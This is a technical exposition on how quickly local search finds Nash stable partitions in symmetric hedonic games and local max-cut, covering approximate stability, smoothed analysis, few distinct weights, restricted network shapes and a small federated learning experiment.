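Small weights guarantee that a coordinator can find one stable partition quickly, but a substantially different one may still be very hard to find. Kobayashi and colleagues proved that finding two different locally optimal cuts is NP-hard even when every edge has weight 1, if several edges may join the same two vertices. The supernode reduction extends this result to hedonic games. Each locally optimal cut corresponds to two Nash stable partitions that differ only in where s and t are, so a third stable partition would give a second cut.

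### Ignoring small gains

Agents may not bother to move for a tiny gain. Cohen (2026), in *Offline Learning of Nash Stable Coalition Structures with Possibly Overlapping Coalitions*, calls an outcome ε-approximately Nash stable if no agent can gain more than ε by moving. If agents move only for gains above ε, the potential rises by more than ε each time. With weights between −1 and 1, they therefore make at most

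n(n − 1)/(2ε) moves,

however many digits the weights have. For 20 agents and ε = 0.01, this is 19,000. The same limit holds for weights up to 2²⁰ if agents ignore gains of up to 1% of 2²⁰.

Exact stability may have little value if the weights are estimates. Suppose each estimate is off by at most η. A move changes the mover's relationship with at most n − 1 others, so the error in the gain is at most (n − 1)η. A partition that is exactly stable for the estimates is therefore (n − 1)η-approximately stable for the true weights. With 20 agents and errors of up to 0.01, an agent could still gain up to 0.19 by moving.

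The bound applies to both party affiliation games and cut games, in which each agent wants to maximise the weight of its edges to the other side. In cut games with positive weights, the tolerance can also be a share of the cut's current weight. Suppose 20 agents have whole-number weights up to 2²⁰ and switch sides only if doing so raises the cut's weight by at least 1%. The cut weighs at least 1 after the first move and never more than about 199 million, so there are at most 1,921 moves. Each extra bit in the weights adds about 70 moves to this limit instead of doubling it. When the agents stop moving, none can gain as much as 1% of the cut's weight by switching sides.

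For hedonic games, this argument needs a score that is never negative, such as the potential plus the absolute values of all negative weights. *Stable and Budget-Feasible Coalition Formation for Clustered Federated Learning* (Hasan, 2026) calls this score "agreement" because it adds the positive weights inside coalitions to the absolute values of the negative weights between them. The limit of 1,921 moves therefore holds for any symmetric game with 20 agents and whole-number weights of at most 2²⁰ in absolute value, regardless of the number of coalitions.

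Hasan also points out that improving moves preserve the quality of the starting partition. If an algorithm first finds a partition with at least 70% of the maximum agreement, the agents can only improve on it.

If the tolerance is a share of the sum of all absolute weights, that share has to shrink as the number of agents grows. With 200 agents, 1% of the sum equals the total of an average agent's own absolute weights, so ignoring gains up to that size would make almost any partition count as stable. Measuring a gain relative to the mover's own utility would avoid this, but it fails for agents who are alone, because their utility is 0 and any gain is infinitely large in proportion.

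The supernode reduction does not prove that approximate stability is hard when agents ignore gains of up to 1% of M. Suppose a party affiliation game has 100 agents, each with ten edges of weight −1. The game has 500 edges, so W can be 501 and M can be 50,101. Agents then ignore gains of up to about 501. Switching sides changes an agent's utility by at most 10, so every split of the 100 agents between the supernodes is stable. The reduction also does not turn an algorithm for approximate stability in party affiliation games into one for hedonic games, where agents have more coalitions to choose from.

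Even an exact equilibrium is easy to find if agents may choose at random. Cohen describes agents who each pick one of k rooms with equal probability. In a symmetric hedonic game, every room then has the same expected value for a given agent, so nobody gains by choosing differently. But as Cohen notes, this method ignores preferences entirely. Once the agents are in their rooms, many may want to move.

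### Random noise in the weights

The games with exponentially long sequences depend on precisely chosen weights. Smoothed analysis measures how long local search takes when an adversary chooses the game but each weight is partly random. In the usual model, the weights are independent random numbers between −1 and 1. The adversary chooses their distributions, but no probability density may exceed a limit φ. For example, a weight distributed uniformly over an interval of width 0.02 has density 50. A larger φ allows less noise, which brings the model closer to the worst case.

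Noise helps because a long sequence requires many moves with extremely small gains, and such moves are unlikely in sparse games. Suppose each agent in a symmetric game has at most d nonzero weights. When an agent moves, its gain is the sum of its weights to the neighbours it joins minus the sum of its weights to those it leaves. Each weight is added, subtracted or left out, so there are at most 3ᵈ possible formulas for each agent's gain. A formula that is not always zero falls between 0 and ε with probability at most φε. The probability that some agent has a possible move with such a small gain is therefore at most n · 3ᵈ · φε.

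If ε = 1/(φn²3ᵈ), this probability is at most 1/n. Otherwise every move gains more than ε. The absolute weights sum to at most nd/2, so the agents make at most

φ · d · 3ᵈ · n³/2 moves.

This is polynomial in n and φ if d grows no faster than the logarithm of n. Without noise, party affiliation games can have exponentially long sequences even with four edges per agent. Elsässer and Tscheuschner used this kind of argument for local max-cut in 2011. They needed only 2ᵈ formulas because every edge of the mover changes between cut and uncut. The calculation works for any number of coalitions.

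An agent with 100 edges has far too many formulas for this method. For general graphs, Etscheid and Röglin therefore added the gains from two consecutive moves by the same vertex. The weights of edges to neighbours that moved an even number of times between those two moves cancel out, which leaves fewer combinations to consider. *Smoothed complexity of local Max-Cut and binary Max-CSP* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2019) improved the resulting bound by analysing longer sequences of moves.

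*Local Max-Cut In Smoothed Polynomial Time* gave the first polynomial bound for complete graphs, in which noise affects the weight between every pair of vertices. *Improving the smoothed complexity of FLIP for max cut problems* (Bibak, Carlson and Chandrasekaran, 2018) lowered the exponent of that bound.

The latest improvement appears to be Schwartzman's *Local Max-Cut on Sparse Graphs* (2023), which covers graphs of low arboricity. The arboricity α is the smallest number of forests (graphs without cycles) that together contain all the edges. A star has arboricity 1 even though its centre may have thousands of edges. Schwartzman divides the vertices into layers so that each vertex has few neighbours in its own layer or later ones. If a vertex moves twice and no neighbour from an earlier layer moves in between, only the edges to those few neighbours affect the combined gain. Such pairs must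 occur regularly in any long sequence of moves.

| Graphs | Smoothed bound on the number of moves | Year |
|---|---|---|
| O(log n) edges per vertex | polynomial | 2011 |
| All graphs | φ · n^(O(log n)) | 2017 |
| Complete graphs | O(φ⁵ · n^15.1) | 2017 |
| Complete graphs | O(φ · n^7.83) | 2018 |
| All graphs | φ · n^(O(√log n)) | 2019 |
| Arboricity at most (log n)^(1−δ), for a fixed δ > 0 | φ times a polynomial | 2023 |

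The bounds for all graphs are only quasipolynomial, and Schwartzman calls proving a polynomial one a major open problem.

Bibak and colleagues extended the analysis beyond two sides to max-k-cut, in which each vertex chooses one of k sides and the score is the total weight of the edges between different sides. Reversing the signs of the weights turns this into a symmetric hedonic game with at most k coalitions. They proved a polynomial smoothed bound for three sides on complete graphs and a quasipolynomial one for k sides on any graph. Ordinary hedonic games allow as many coalitions as agents, so results for a fixed k do not cover them fully.

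Two features of real groups could also undo the benefits of noise. First, noise may affect each agent's opinion separately. Two agents then no longer value each other equally, and the game may lose its potential function, so the model needs noise in the weight that each pair shares. Second, friends may move together. Michel and Scott (2023) showed in *Superpolynomial smoothed complexity of 3-FLIP in Local Max-Cut* that when up to three vertices can change sides at once, local search can take more than polynomially many steps despite the noise.

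### Few different weights

A game can have enormous weights and still converge quickly if the weights take only a few different values. Ganian and colleagues prove this for a family of local search problems by counting the possible scores. The family includes local max-cut on graphs with a bounded number of edges per vertex. It does not include hedonic games, but the same counting argument works for them.

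If a symmetric game has k different nonzero weights, its potential depends only on how many pairs of each weight share a coalition. Each of these k numbers lies between 0 and n(n − 1)/2, so the potential has O(n²ᵏ) possible values and the agents make at most that many moves. Suppose 20 agents value friends at 1 and enemies at −2²⁰. The number of possible values is largest when half of the 190 pairs are friends and half are enemies, which gives 96 × 96 = 9,216 values and at most 9,215 moves. The bound from the sum of the absolute weights is nearly 100 million moves. A game can be hard only if its weights are very large and take many different values.

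The exponent 2k grows with the number of different weights, k. Ganian and colleagues avoid this when each step changes only a few items. They use a method by Frank and Tardos that replaces the k weights with whole numbers of limited size without changing which steps are improvements. For symmetric games in which each agent has at most Δ nonzero weights, this gives a bound of f(k, Δ) · n moves, for some function f. This is an example of fixed-parameter tractability, which confines the rapid growth to the parameters k and Δ. But f is very large: with two different weights and four edges per agent, the theorem allows replacement weights of more than 10¹⁵, so simple counting gives a better bound for any realistic group.

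A stable partition can be hard to find even when it is known to be only a few moves away. With 20 agents there are up to 380 possible moves from each partition, so trying every sequence of three moves can mean checking about 55 million sequences, and trying every sequence of six can mean checking about 3 × 10¹⁵. Ganian and colleagues show that for FLIP and a weighted independent set problem, the exponent in the running time must grow with the distance to the nearest local optimum, under a standard assumption in parameterized complexity.

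In the construction for independent sets, the search can end after k − 1 steps if it adds the vertices of an independent set hidden in a graph. If no such set exists, every sequence eventually reaches a region where all local optima are exponentially many steps away. A fast way to find the short sequence would therefore reveal whether the hidden set exists. The proof does not cover hedonic games, but the games in the supernode reduction also have a short, hard-to-find sequence from the singleton partition.

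### Networks with a simple shape

Restricting who can form a coalition helps less than restricting the weights. Igarashi and Elkind showed in *Hedonic Games with Graph-restricted Communication* that finding a Nash stable partition of a symmetric game remains PLS-complete even when the communication network is a star. Agents who communicate only through the centre can still place large weights on each other, so the weights can be complicated even when the network is very simple.

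The result is the same if newcomers need the consent of the members they are directly linked to. On a star, an agent who wants to join the centre needs only the centre's consent, and in the reduction the centre accepts everyone.

On a path, by contrast, Igarashi and Elkind's algorithm decides in polynomial time whether a Nash stable partition exists and finds one if so, even without symmetry or additive utilities. This is possible because a path has few connected coalitions. Twenty agents on a path have 210, since each coalition is an unbroken stretch, while twenty agents on a star have 524,307. The algorithm chooses one agent as the root and works towards it from the far ends of the network. For each connected coalition, it checks whether the agents beyond it can form stable coalitions such that nobody wants to cross the boundary. With n agents and s connected coalitions, it needs O(n²s²)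 comparisons between coalitions.

Restricting the weights makes the problem easy even on a star. For symmetric aversion to enemies games, where friends are worth 1 and enemies −n, Igarashi and Elkind start with a coalition of only the centre and keep adding agents who are friends with everyone already in it. After at most n − 1 additions, nobody outside can profitably join and nobody inside wants to leave.

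A Nash stable partition is also easy to find when coalitions are unrestricted and the graph of nonzero weights has no cycles. We can put agents in the same coalition whenever a chain of positive edges connects them. No coalition then contains a negative edge, since that edge would complete a cycle. Each agent is with everyone it shares a positive edge with and no one it shares a negative edge with, so the partition is Nash stable, however large the weights are.

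If only two coalitions are allowed, improving moves also converge quickly on trees. *Exponential Local Search in Bounded-Occurrence MAX-CSP* credits Kaznatcheev, Cohen and Jeavons with proving that when two-valued variables interact in pairs and the graph of interactions is a tree, every improving sequence has at most quadratic length, whatever the weights. Party affiliation games on trees are a special case.

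### Observed numbers of moves

Hasan measured how quickly groups settle in federated learning, in which participants train a shared model without pooling their data. Each coalition trained its own image classifier, and payments gave each pair of participants a symmetric weight based on how much they benefited from training together. In the main setting, Hasan ran the Nash dynamics nine times on each of the study's five four-participant instances, with different starting partitions and orders of moves. All 45 runs reached a stable partition in at most four moves, with a mean of 1.53.

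Some runs began at the stable partition and needed no moves, which lowers the mean. The stable partition was also simple, with everyone alone in three instances and one pair and two participants alone in the other two. The symmetric weights did matter, however, because when coalitions divided their surplus equally instead, three of the five instances had no Nash stable partition, and all the runs Hasan tested on them cycled.

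These numbers provide almost no evidence about the worst case. Four agents have only 15 partitions, so no improving sequence can exceed 14 moves, whatever the weights. Hasan limited the study to four participants to train a model for every coalition and check every partition, and does not claim that larger groups would behave the same way. At n = 4, n² and 2ⁿ are both 16, so an experiment to distinguish polynomial from exponential growth would have to increase the number of agents and include games with large, varied weights.
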